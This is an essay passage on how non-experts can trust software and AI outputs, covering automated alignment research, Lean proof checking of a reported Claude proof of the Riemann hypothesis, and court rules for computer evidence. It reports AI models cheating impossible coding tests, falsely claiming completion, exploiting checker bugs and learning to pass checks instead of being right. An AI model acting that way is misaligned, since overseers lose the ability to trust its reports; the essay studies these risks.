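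Someone who chooses a chatbot for moral advice because its answers seem wise is in this position. The danger grows if developers train the chatbot on its users' approval, because it will tend to learn the users' mistakes along with their preferences.

Dam safety is not an island, because anyone can recognise a burst dam, but dams rarely burst, and the evidence usually comes too late. Nguyen calls such near-islands "cognitive swamps" and offers high-end finance before the mortgage crash as a possible example. The council can look to other fields for evidence, since engineers use the same soil tests and pressure gauges for buildings and tunnels, where failures show up sooner.

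Laypeople may also need some expertise to apply Goldman's and Anderson's criteria. A councillor can count how many of a program's past verdicts on dams were right, but she may need an engineer to tell her whether those dams were similar enough to the town's for the count to be relevant. Answering that question takes less work than a full inspection, and she can ask an engineer who has no stake in the answer.

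### When nobody can check the answers

In the cases so far, somebody could have checked the program's answers, even if the council couldn't. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, consider a case in which experts can't check them either. Alignment research tries to make sure that AI systems act as people intend. One proposal is to have AI agents do more and more of this research, until they largely produce the estimate of whether the next, more capable system is secretly pursuing its own goals. Researchers can't test that estimate by releasing the system and waiting, because a mistake could be catastrophic.

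Bowkis and colleagues call a task, such as proving a theorem, crisp if it has clear criteria for success, and fuzzy if it doesn't. People can easily supervise some fuzzy tasks, such as recognising a picture of a bus, even though they would find it hard to write down the rule. On other fuzzy tasks, human judgement is systematically flawed. These probably include deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a much more capable one.

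Models' success at writing doesn't show that their skill will carry over to tasks where the feedback is unsound. An optimist can point out that models write well even though writing is fuzzy and much of their training used tasks with checkable answers. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people are good at recognising good writing, so developers could train models on sound feedback.

The dam example shows why a longer record may not help. Suppose the program is one of two kinds: A has learned to recognise unsafe dams, and B has learned to give verdicts that pass any check engineers can carry out. Both are right 90% of the time on dams that engineers can check. On dams with faults that no inspection can reveal, A is still right 90% of the time, but B only 50%. A and B are equally likely to give a verdict that an engineer confirms, so each confirmed verdict has a likelihood ratio of 1 between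 them. If the council began by thinking the two kinds equally likely, then after a thousand confirmed verdicts it should still expect the program to be right only 70% of the time on dams with hidden faults. The council could settle its earlier doubt about old earth dams by testing the program on some, but it can't test the program on faults that no inspection can reveal.

If the program had a good record on many different kinds of dam, few people would start out thinking B was as likely as A, because real understanding is the simplest explanation for such a record. Bowkis and colleagues take something like B seriously because of how developers train AI systems. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. The remaining errors may also be unlike human ones. In one of their examples, an AI agent puts the word "scheming" in the file name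 of a test for scheming, which gives the test away to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not think to look for it.

They also cite developers' own tests of two models from earlier in 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and in 29% of attempts GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished. The testers could recognise this because they knew the tasks were impossible. With an open research question, nobody knows whether an honest success is possible, so a false report is much harder to spot.

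Correlated errors are a problem here too. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by AI agents, each giving some evidence that the next system is safe. If each paper independently doubled the odds of safety, together they would multiply the odds by 1,024. But all ten might rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. If that theory is wrong, all ten could fail, even if every experiment was sound.

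Human scientists also make shared mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a substance supposed to carry light waves, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to give it up. Science usually recovers from such errors because people keep testing ideas and can survive being wrong. Bowkis and colleagues think that alignment research may not get a second chance, and that errors in AI research will be harder to find than errors in human research. They support this comparison with arguments and examples, but nobody has yet measured the difference. The choice between AI agents and human researchers depends on that difference, because the humans would have to make the same uncheckable judgements.

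In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. This is the council's choice between the argument and the source. When nobody can evaluate the output, people have to evaluate the process, including how developers trained the system and how it behaves on related tasks. But evidence from related tasks also has to carry over to the task in question. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn to design better ones. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, the model may only learn to predict the results of bad tests.

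They suggest two ways to study the problem using questions with known answers. Researchers could let non-experts supervise an AI system on tasks that experts can mark afterwards. Or they could give the system research problems that people solved after its training data ended, and see whether it reaches the same results.

The council's inspectorate could do something similar with dams that are due for demolition, by recording the program's verdict and then having engineers dig through the embankment for faults that no inspection could have revealed. As with Goldman's eclipse, anybody could then check a verdict that nobody could check before. The test would also distinguish A from B quickly. If the program were right about nine such dams out of ten, the result would favour A by about 40 to 1, and the council could expect the program to be right for about 89% of the dams that nobody can check,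 up from 70%. The test would have to use dams that the firm did not help choose, and demolished dams may be in worse condition than the town's.

Alignment researchers have a partial equivalent in weaker AI systems, whose faults people can often still find. They can ask an AI agent to assess one of these systems and compare its assessment with what people find. But Bowkis and colleagues warn that methods that work on these systems may stop working on ones more capable than people, which are the systems researchers most need an answer about.

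## Proofs that only a computer can check

A program can check every step of a proof, however long it is and whoever wrote it, whereas nobody can check a verdict about faults that no inspection reveals. A non-expert could then accept a proof on its merits without following it. Philosophers have disagreed since the 1970s about whether she would be doing that or only trusting a different machine.

### The four-colour theorem

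Any map can be coloured with at most four colours so that no two neighbouring regions match. *The Journey of the Four Colour Theorem Through Time* (Calude, 2001) counts this among the simplest mathematical problems to state. It stayed open for more than a century, until Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They reduced the problem to 1,834 cases, which a computer took over a month to work through. They later wrote that nobody could check the proof without a computer.

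The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that anyone who accepted this proof was relying on an experiment. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, explain that his argument depends on the premise that carefully written computer programs reliably output true claims. Pure reasoning can't establish this, just as it can't establish that a thermometer works. Tymoczko concluded that people know the theorem, but only as they know the result of an experiment. *The Uses of Argument in Mathematics* shows the same dependence by laying the proof out as an argument that assumes somebody programmed the computer properly and its hardware had no defects. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied to Tymoczko that mathematics had in some sense always been empirical. Someone who relies on a long hand calculation also assumes that whoever did it made no mistakes.

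Tyler Burge rejected Tymoczko's conclusion in 1998 and compared the computer to memory. A mathematician halfway through a proof may remember that she has already proved some smaller result, and carry on. She isn't doing an experiment on her brain, and she doesn't need evidence that her memory is reliable, as long as she has no reason to doubt it. Burge thought the same about other people's word, and he extended the idea to Appel and Haken's computer, which was doing their reasoning for them. If they had learned that it was malfunctioning, they would have lost their right to believe the result, but they didn't first have to prove that it was working.

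Burge's argument applies better to Appel and Haken than to a layperson. They knew exactly what the program was doing at each moment, because it made checks they could have made by hand with enough time. Burge contrasts this with a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can understand. A good record may justify believing the genius, but Burge thinks it does so only in the way it would justify believing a thermometer. Duede and Davey compare language models to the genius, since nobody can say what procedure they follow. A councillor who has never seen the four-colour program seems to be in much the same position with it as with the genius. She has to rely on its record, or on people who understand it, as in Hardwig's chain of trust.

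Duede and Davey argue that people can know a theorem by reason alone if a checking program they understand accepts a language model's proof of it. In their view, this holds even if the model is opaque and the proof is too long for anyone to read.

In a passage that jasonhong quoted on the forum Hacker News, the mathematician William Thurston attributed the four-colour controversy to people's wish to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true. He thought doubts about the theorem's truth had little to do with it. The wish to understand is also behind much of the argument about the proofs that AI systems now produce.

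### How a proof checker works

Appel and Haken's program did one job, and anyone who doubted the result had to study that program. A proof checker can check a proof of any theorem, provided somebody writes it in the checker's language. Here is a very short proof in Lean, the most popular of these languages:

```
theorem dam_unsafe (Wet Weak Unsafe : Prop)
    (h1 : Wet → Weak) (h2 : Weak → Unsafe) (h3 : Wet) : Unsafe :=
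  h2 (h1 h3)
```

The first line introduces three statements, that the clay is wet, that the clay is weak, and that the dam is unsafe. The second line lists the assumptions and ends with the conclusion that the dam is unsafe. The assumptions are that if the clay is wet, it is weak (h1), that if the clay is weak, the dam is unsafe (h2), and that the clay is wet (h3). The third line is the proof.

The part of Lean that accepts or rejects the proof is a small program called the kernel. It starts from the innermost brackets:

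1. h3 is a proof that the clay is wet.
2. h1 turns any proof that the clay is wet into a proof that it is weak, so "h1 h3" is a proof that the clay is weak.
3. h2 turns that into a proof that the dam is unsafe, which is the stated conclusion, so the kernel accepts.

If the author had skipped the middle step and written "h2 h3", the kernel would have rejected the proof, because h2 needs a proof that the clay is weak and h3 proves only that it is wet. Most of the readers in Park and colleagues' experiment overlooked a missing step of this kind. The kernel can get from one line to the next only by applying a rule, so it rejects any proof with such a gap.

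People who write longer proofs in Lean don't write out every step. A large part of the software fills in the details, and a smaller part, the kernel, then checks the result. The larger part is complicated and has bugs, but these should do no harm as long as the kernel is sound.

### What a judge still has to trust

A proof that passes can still mislead in four ways, and a person with no mathematics can do something about each of them.

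| Possible fault | What a non-expert can do |
|---|---|
| The kernel accepts an invalid step | Run the proof through kernels that other people wrote |
| The proof relies on an extra axiom | Have Lean list the axioms and compare them with the standard ones |
| The hardware makes a mistake | Repeat the check on other machines |
| The formal statement isn't the question people meant to ask | Ask experts in the subject to read the statement |

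The first fault is a real possibility. Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, asked fellow Lean users how to protect Lean against cranks and AI-written proofs, and their discussion includes a history of Lean's failures. In May 2025 Mario Carneiro found a bug that made the kernel unsound, and the developers fixed it. A few weeks earlier, Wang Jingting had noticed that some proofs published with DeepSeek-Prover V2, an AI system that writes Lean, were false. They exploited a bug in an old version of Lean, in which a command that failed to find the next step could mark it as finished without a warning. That bug was outside the kernel, and listing a proof's axioms would have exposed it.

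AI systems make such bugs more dangerous because they can try many arguments, like the firm in the earlier example that tested ten versions on a reader. If a checker wrongly accepts one invalid proof in a million, a person who submits one will almost certainly fail, but a program that submits ten thousand has about a 1% chance of getting at least one accepted. If developers also reward the program whenever the checker accepts a proof, it may learn to look for the bugs.

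A second kernel removes most of this danger, because the program wasn't trained with it. Programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. The council couldn't get the same independence by asking three language models, which tend to make the same mistakes. Kernels could also share a mistake if their programmers all misread the same rule, but the rules are few and many people have studied them.

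Axioms are statements that a proof takes for granted. Lean has three standard ones, one of which allows you to pick a member from any collection that has members. An author can add a fourth that assumes the very thing to be proved, but Lean can print the full list of axioms that any theorem depends on, and a reader needs no training to compare that list with the standard three.

The formal statement is harder to judge. A kernel confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but a small slip in that statement can turn a famous problem into a trivial one. Laypeople can't read the statement, so they have to trust someone else to check it. Lean's developers have written a tool called Comparator, which checks that a proof establishes a statement in a separate file, but someone the layperson trusts has to write that file. Timothy Chow observed in Rute's discussion that checking the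 statement is much easier for a well-known problem than for a minor result in a new paper. Many people know exactly how a famous conjecture should be stated, while an ordinary referee may struggle to tell whether the Lean version of an obscure one matches the English.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The largest test of these safeguards so far came in November 2026. Prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, are divisible only by themselves and 1. Mathematicians know roughly how many there are below any large number, and the Riemann hypothesis limits how far the true count can differ from that estimate. Bernhard Riemann stated it in 1859 as a claim about a formula called the zeta function. He proposed that every point where the function equals zero lies on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions.

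Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's AI model Claude. On 20 November he published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean. No human, including Alpöge, has read all of the code. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and Hindustan Times (2026) reports that he warned his own summary of Claude's parts might make no sense. He had said that a written version would exceed 250,000 pages. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that he later called this figure a joke and admitted that the code "is full of garbage obviously, but compiles".

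As sources go, this is an unpromising one. A language model wrote much of the argument, and the person who vouched for it couldn't explain all of it. Yet the next day two organisations certified the proof. They were the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops the language, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* lists the four things they confirmed:

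1. The formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis correctly.
2. The code compiles, so there are no gaps or errors that Lean can detect. Dozens of people rebuilt it and found none, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).
3. The theorem that the code proves is the one in the formal statement. They used two separate comparison tools to rule out an easier substitute.
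4. The proof is valid. Lean's own kernel and several independent ones accepted it, and it uses only the three standard axioms.

For the last check, they exported the bare proof to a separate file so that nothing in Alpöge's code could interfere with the checkers. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. Those proofs also need checking, so the regress that troubled Durán and Formanek remains, but each of these checkers is tiny compared with the 17 million lines.

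The formal statement didn't come from Alpöge or Claude. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that added the theory of the zeta function and a statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib at least twenty months before the proof. The people who wrote the statement couldn't have shaped it to suit an argument that didn't exist yet. In Rute's discussion, eleven months before the proof, Elliot Glazer already thought people had scrutinised the statement thoroughly. It is also short enough for a number theorist to read in a few minutes, though it depends on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function.

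Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, repeated the checks and published a log. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that he compiled all 175,187 files. One independent checker accepted the proof in about 28 minutes, and con-leche did so in just over three. Another stopped on five files when it reached a limit on the number of steps, but accepted them once he raised the limit. Sutherland also tested whether the proof could produce other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. This checked the formal statement of the hypothesis, because a faulty version would probably not have led to all of them.

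James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, told *The New York Times* that he was 98% or 99% certain the proof was correct. That figure applies to the proof, not the hypothesis, which almost nobody had doubted. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* argues that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at once. The proof could also fail if the formal statement were faulty, but people had examined that part of the code most closely. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the listing doesn't indicate whether this proof has a flaw.

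By 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that this version also passed the checks. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that the shorter version takes an hour or two on an ordinary one. A layperson with a good home computer can therefore repeat the check, but still needs someone else to vouch for the statement being proved.

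### Why the author stops mattering

In the earlier examples, laypeople had to consider an argument's source because they couldn't tell how good the argument was. With a proof checker, they can find out whether it is valid, so they can judge it without considering who wrote it.

Suppose that a valid proof always passes a set of independent checks and an invalid one passes once in a million times. Suppose also that half of a famous mathematician's proofs are valid, but only one in a thousand of a crank's. Before the checks, the mathematician's proof is 500 times as likely to be valid as the crank's. After a proof has passed, the chance that it is invalid is about one in a million if it is the mathematician's and one in a thousand if it is the crank's. The author's reputation still makes a difference, but one too small to matter for most purposes.

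On the day of Alpöge's announcement, a Stanford mathematician released a rival proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unfinished 940-page manuscript that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, reports that about ninety people, with help from AI agents, translated it into Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed and showed that the whole argument rested on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself. Although experts could read Masullo's proof and not Alpöge's, in both cases the translation into Lean let outsiders learn quickly whether the argument worked.

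### Whether this is still trust in authority

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, believes results that Lean has verified, but he calls this "basically an appeal to authority" in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). The piece, written a week before the Riemann announcement, discusses 722 articles of new results that OpenAI had released in October, many of them with Lean code. Friedman follows Descartes, who would accept nothing until he was entirely convinced of it. By that standard, Friedman says, he doesn't know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them himself.

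Friedman illustrates the conviction he has in mind with the fact that a straight line can cross a circle at no more than two points. Someone who doubts this can try to picture a line that crosses at three, and the failed attempt will convince them. Friedman also draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes a proof as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who concedes only when forced to. Lean can check a proof in the sceptic's place, and more strictly than any person. But a mathematician who relies on Lean instead of raising her own doubts gets a certificate without the clearer mental picture those doubts would have given her.

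Friedman is right that users of Lean are trusting somebody. McBurnett downloaded all of OpenAI's Lean proofs and checked them himself, though he says he didn't understand any of them. He no longer had to take OpenAI's word that the proofs passed, but he was relying on the people who built Lean. Lean is a much better authority than the company that wants credit for the results, because its rules are public, anyone can run it, and rival programmers can write a kernel to test it against.

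Mathematicians also relied on authority before Lean. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* describes a "trust bottleneck" in which no researcher can verify every result she builds on, so mathematicians tend to rely on authors they know and journals they trust. Few people would have time to apply Descartes' standard to every result they use, so for most results the choice is between trusting a proof checker and trusting a referee.

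### Certainty without understanding

De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that Alpöge's 17 million lines are not a proof. They think mathematicians must be able to share and understand a proof, and that it must explain why the theorem is true. They say proofs have a special standing because they give reasons that don't depend on testimony. Mathematicians do trust one another in practice, but in principle any of them can check a proof alone.

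De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge the usual view that mathematicians' proofs, despite gaps and small mistakes, establish their results because someone could in principle turn them into complete formal proofs. This view has made formal proof the ideal for many people. De Toffoli and Duede think the flood of formal proofs from AI systems may lead mathematicians to reconsider that ideal and ask what they wanted from proofs in the first place.

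Duede's earlier paper with Davey contains a partial answer to this one. If a transparent checker can give people knowledge of a theorem whose proof nobody can read, then an unreadable proof can still justify belief. The remaining objection is that such a proof doesn't explain anything, and hardly anyone disputes that. Maynard said of the hypothesis, "We really wanted to know why it was true." Kevin Buzzard, quoted by McBurnett, said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Mathematicians had also hoped that a proof would bring ideas they could use on other problems.

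Frank Calegari, a number theorist in Chicago, concludes that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things". In the past one rarely came without the other, since nobody could check a proof without following it. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. Calegari teaches his students that understanding is the goal, but he defended Alpöge, writing, "Now the work on RH can begin." He borrowed the image of a library that holds every possible book, and said Alpöge had found the right one.

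Later events support Calegari. Within days, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had directed AI models to write a 265-page explanation of the original proof, though several steps were still missing. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State produced a 73-page account in which he marks exactly which steps he takes on trust. Knowing that the theorem is true makes this work safer, because nobody risks spending years on an argument that turns out to be wrong. It is too early to say whether the explanations will contain the ideas that mathematicians hoped for.

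For a non-expert, the loss is smaller than De Toffoli and Duede's argument might suggest. Only people with the training have ever been able to check a proof for themselves. A councillor could not have followed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in any form, and would have believed it on the word of a few referees. She can now rely on several independent programs, which she can run herself, and on the mathematicians who read the statement. But she still benefits when experts understand a result, because they can tell her what follows from it and what doesn't.

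### Questions that a checker can't settle

Lean can certify a theorem only because someone can state in full what it would mean for the theorem to be true. Hindustan Times notes that medicine and materials science have nothing comparable. Dam safety is a mixed case. The firm could write the calculations in the forty pages as a formal proof, and a kernel would confirm that the verdict follows from the assumptions. The kernel would not check the assumptions themselves, so it would accept the three-line proof even if the clay were completely dry.

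Suppose, as before, that every argument for a false flag contains one fatal error and arguments for true flags contain none. If two-fifths of those errors are in the reasoning and the rest are in the assumptions, a proof that passes a perfect check of its reasoning would raise the probability of danger only from 33% to 45%. If an engineer who can recognise nine out of ten bad assumptions then approved the proof's assumptions, the probability would rise to 89%.

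The statement would be a problem too, because the firm would write it and nobody else would have had a reason to read it. Mathematicians, by contrast, had examined the formal Riemann hypothesis for well over a year before anyone proved it. The firm might define "unsafe" so broadly that almost any old dam would qualify. The council's engineer would need to read that definition as well, but a formal proof would at least shorten her work, because she would examine a page or two of definitions and assumptions instead of forty pages of argument.

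## How courts treat software they cannot assess

The council can put off its decision while an engineer reads the assumptions, but a criminal court has to convict or acquit on the evidence the two sides bring. Jurors and trial judges usually don't know how the software behind that evidence works. The law therefore has to decide whether the side relying on the software must show that it was right or the other side must show that it was wrong, and English law has tried both.

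### From proof to presumption

According to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required whoever offered a computer's output as evidence to show that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking improper use had made it inaccurate. They also had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the output.

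The test could be easy to pass. In *R v Shephard* (1993), a shoplifting case, the House of Lords accepted a store detective's word that the shop's tills and central computer had been working, although she was not a computer expert.

In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing section 69 without replacing it. It thought that most computer errors were either obvious or came from data entered wrongly. Courts could fall back on an older rule, which presumed that mechanical instruments were in order unless there was evidence to the contrary. Parliament agreed, and since 2000 the courts have applied a presumption of reliability, which the ministry sums up as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show that it isn't. If a defendant can show that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution has to prove that it was working.

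Both rules test whether the computer was working properly, but a computer can work properly and still produce a false output. The dam program is working as its makers intended when it flags 20% of safe dams. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, told the ministry that section 69 and the presumption were both outdated for probabilistic systems. A court needs to know such a system's error rates, and neither rule requires anyone to supply them.

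### Why sub-postmasters could not rebut it

Post Office branches used accounting software called Horizon, supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed that a branch was short of money, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster responsible. More than 900 sub-postmasters faced prosecution, many based on Horizon's figures, and the Post Office brought most of the cases itself. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could make it show shortfalls that didn't exist.

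To rebut the presumption, a sub-postmaster needed evidence that Horizon might have been wrong. She could say that she hadn't taken the money and that the figures made no sense, but a guilty person might say the same. The Post Office and Fujitsu held the useful evidence, which was in complaints from other branches and in Fujitsu's records of known errors. She couldn't easily say which records she needed, because she didn't know what kind of bug to look for. Before Seema Misra's trial in 2010, her lawyers asked repeatedly for more Horizon data, but the trial went ahead without much of it. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

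Other defendants pleaded guilty to a lesser charge because they saw no way to prove the figures wrong, so no court examined Horizon in their cases.

Software can be right nearly all the time and still be poor evidence of theft. In a hypothetical network of 10,000 branches, 20 sub-postmasters steal during the year. Every theft shows up as a shortfall, and the software also creates a false shortfall in 0.5% of the honest branches, or about 50. The accounts are then right in 99.5% of branches, but only 20 of the 70 shortfalls, or 29%, are thefts. For 95% of the shortfalls to be thefts, the software could create a false one in no more than about one branch in 10,000. A court that presumes the computer was working does not have to ask how often it creates false shortfalls.

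The number of cases was also evidence. A sudden rise in shortfalls across the country could mean that many sub-postmasters had started stealing at once, or that one piece of software was faulty. Each jury saw a single branch, and only the Post Office could see them all.

### Whether to blame the presumption

Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* calls for urgent reform of the law and argues that the presumption rested on mistaken conclusions by the Law Commission. Horizon supports this criticism, because its false shortfalls were not obvious and were not caused by typing errors. The article also mentions revelations in August 2025 that officials had covered up a bug in the courts' own computer systems that made evidence disappear or appear to be missing.

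Ministers instead blamed the convictions on deliberate failures to investigate and disclose evidence, which kept sub-postmasters from challenging Horizon effectively, according to the technology news site DIGIT. They added that changing the presumption could not protect a court from a party that misled it.

This has some merit. Prosecutors already had a legal duty to disclose material that might help the defence, and the Post Office broke it. Bringing back section 69 might not have saved many defendants either. The Post Office could have called a Fujitsu engineer to say that Horizon was working, and after *Shephard* that would probably have been enough.

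But under the present law, the presumption lets a prosecutor rely on the computer without ever looking at its error records. If the law required those records before a court would accept the output, a prosecutor who failed to look could not use the output, and one who wanted to hide a bug would have to lie. Some would, but more people are willing to avoid asking about errors than to sign a false statement.

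At the ministry's request, a group of lawyers and computer scientists proposed something close to this in a paper submitted in November 2020, according to the Institute of Advanced Legal Studies' *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020). The group wanted the side relying on a computer to disclose the known bugs and give evidence that the people responsible had developed and managed the system properly. A defendant could use such records without understanding the program, for example by looking for a bug that had caused shortfalls elsewhere and asking whether it could have affected her branch. Another proposal would keep the presumption but make it a crime to withhold evidence collected for a prosecution.

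In January 2025 the ministry asked the public whether the presumption was still fit for purpose. It suggested limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of a program that detects fraud. The reform would not cover evidence that a device merely captures or records, such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings. This distinction is hard to defend for the breathalyser, which calculates a result from a measurement. That result could be false, so by Roth's test the breathalyser is a source. The ministry probably left it out for practical reasons, since it notes that courts handle many driving cases and says that any reform has to be workable.

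In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed bringing back section 69. She explained that prosecutors would have to offer "a reasonable demonstration" that their hardware and software were reliable, so that the defence could examine and challenge it (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). In September 2026, 17 months after its consultation closed, the ministry was still promising a summary of the responses "in due course". As of December 2026, the presumption remains in place.

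### The American test for experts

American federal courts have no general presumption like the English one, and they examine experts closely. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side that calls an expert has to satisfy the trial judge that four things are more likely than not:

- The expert's knowledge will help the jury, or the trial judge if there is no jury, to decide the case.
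- The evidence rests on sufficient facts or data.
- It comes from reliable principles and methods.
- The expert has applied them reliably to the facts of the case.

An engineer who used the dam program and testified about its verdict would have to defend the survey data, the program's method and how she applied it to this dam. Witnesses who know less about a program have less to prove about it, so a councillor who simply read out the word "unsafe" would have less to defend. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces an abstract in which the law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from telling a jury that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

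The committee that drafts federal evidence rules tried to close this gap with a new Rule 707. Furman (2025) explains the reasoning in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*. Courts usually exclude hearsay, a statement made outside court, because nobody can cross-examine the person who made it. The committee thought the hearsay rule probably didn't fit machines, which can never be cross-examined. It thought machine output was more like expert evidence, where the main concern is whether the method is reliable. Bellin, by contrast, looks for his solution in the hearsay rule.

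The first draft covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert witness and that would be subject to Rule 702 if a witness testified to it. A court could admit this evidence only if it met the four tests above, Rule 702(a)-(d). The draft made an exception for "the output of basic scientific instruments", such as thermometers and electronic scales.

According to a note with the draft, courts should ask, among other things, whether the data used to train a system represents the kind of people involved in the case, and whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar enough to those of the case.

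### Too broad, too narrow or unnecessary

In May 2025 the committee voted 8 to 1 to publish the draft for comment, with the Justice Department opposed. Furman stressed that publishing the draft did not mean the committee expected to adopt it. The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026).

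The National Law Review describes several objections to the rule. The American Association for Justice, which represents lawyers who sue on behalf of injured people, said the rule was so broad that it could cover location data and security footage, which courts routinely accept. Others found it too narrow because it wouldn't apply if a party denied having used AI. The Justice Department thought Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and the new rule addressed problems that might never arise. But the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) notes that the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

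The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argued that the rule would probably encourage unreliable evidence, and other critics worried that it would show parties how to do without an expert. Andrea Roth, whose work on machine testimony helped shape the debate, replied that parties could already do so, writing that "the status quo already allows this" (quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*). Her reply is persuasive up to a point, because a test that some machines pass is stricter than no test. It would be less persuasive if trial judges now exclude such evidence on other grounds and would feel bound to admit it under a new rule.

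Another concern was that experts on complex AI systems are expensive, so a rule that requires them favours whoever has more money. In the Horizon cases, though, the richer side relied on the software, so making it pay for proof would have helped the weaker side. If an injured patient relies on an AI diagnosis to show that a hospital missed her illness, the weaker side has to pay.

The committee rewrote the draft in May 2026. The new version covers "artificial intelligence" instead of anything "machine-generated", and requires a party to notify its opponent before using such evidence. An expert would "ordinarily" have to explain how the system reliably produced its output. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests that found few errors.

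According to the accompanying note, courts should usually find that a system nobody can explain hasn't been shown to use a reliable method. The party offering its output can overcome this, but needs an expert to describe how developers trained the system and establish, for example through validation studies, that it seldom makes mistakes. This is close to computational reliabilism, which also accepts an opaque process if there is good evidence that it is reliable. The note adds that courts should ask whether independent evaluators and the other side can get access to the system, so that the developer isn't the only one to have tested it.

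When a trial judge admits such evidence, the jury may give it too much weight. The note suggests telling jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. General warnings of this kind had little effect in the experiments with chatbots, and a judge's instruction may well fail to correct jurors' automation bias.

The committee did not put the new version out for comment, and in June 2026 the body above it sent the proposal back for further study. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that experts at a hearing in Boston on 15 October struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from the ordinary use of software. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" their work on AI rules.

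Definitions are a problem partly because the rule depends on the kind of machine. Horizon was ordinary accounting software, so the 2026 draft might not have covered it, although the 2025 draft could have. A court that wants to know how often a system is wrong needs the same evidence whether or not the system counts as AI. Ontario has also considered requiring parties in its civil courts to show that any AI-generated evidence they offer is valid and reliable.

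### A tool that nobody could explain

In April 2026 an English court rejected an AI tool mainly because nobody could explain its results. More than 10,000 former members of the armed forces were claiming against the Ministry of Defence for hearing loss. The ministry accepted that all of them had been exposed to enough noise to damage their hearing, but the loss could have had other causes, so doctors needed a way to recognise noise damage from an audiogram, a chart of the quietest sounds a person can hear at each pitch.

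The claimants' expert, Brian Moore, had developed several methods. One of them, MLP(18), was a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples. In *David Abbott & Ors v Ministry of Defence*, Garnham (2026) held that MLP(18) was "entirely unsuitable as a means of establishing a case in litigation". He preferred another of Moore's methods, rM-NIHL, a set of written rules about the shape of the audiogram.

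The network was the better test on the published figures. The table shows how often each method gave a positive result for men with and without exposure to military noise.

| Method | Exposed | Not exposed | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP(18) | 98.6% | 9.8% | 10 |
| rM-NIHL, positive in at least one ear | 98% | 37% | 2.6 |
| rM-NIHL, positive in both ears | 76% | 5% | 15 |

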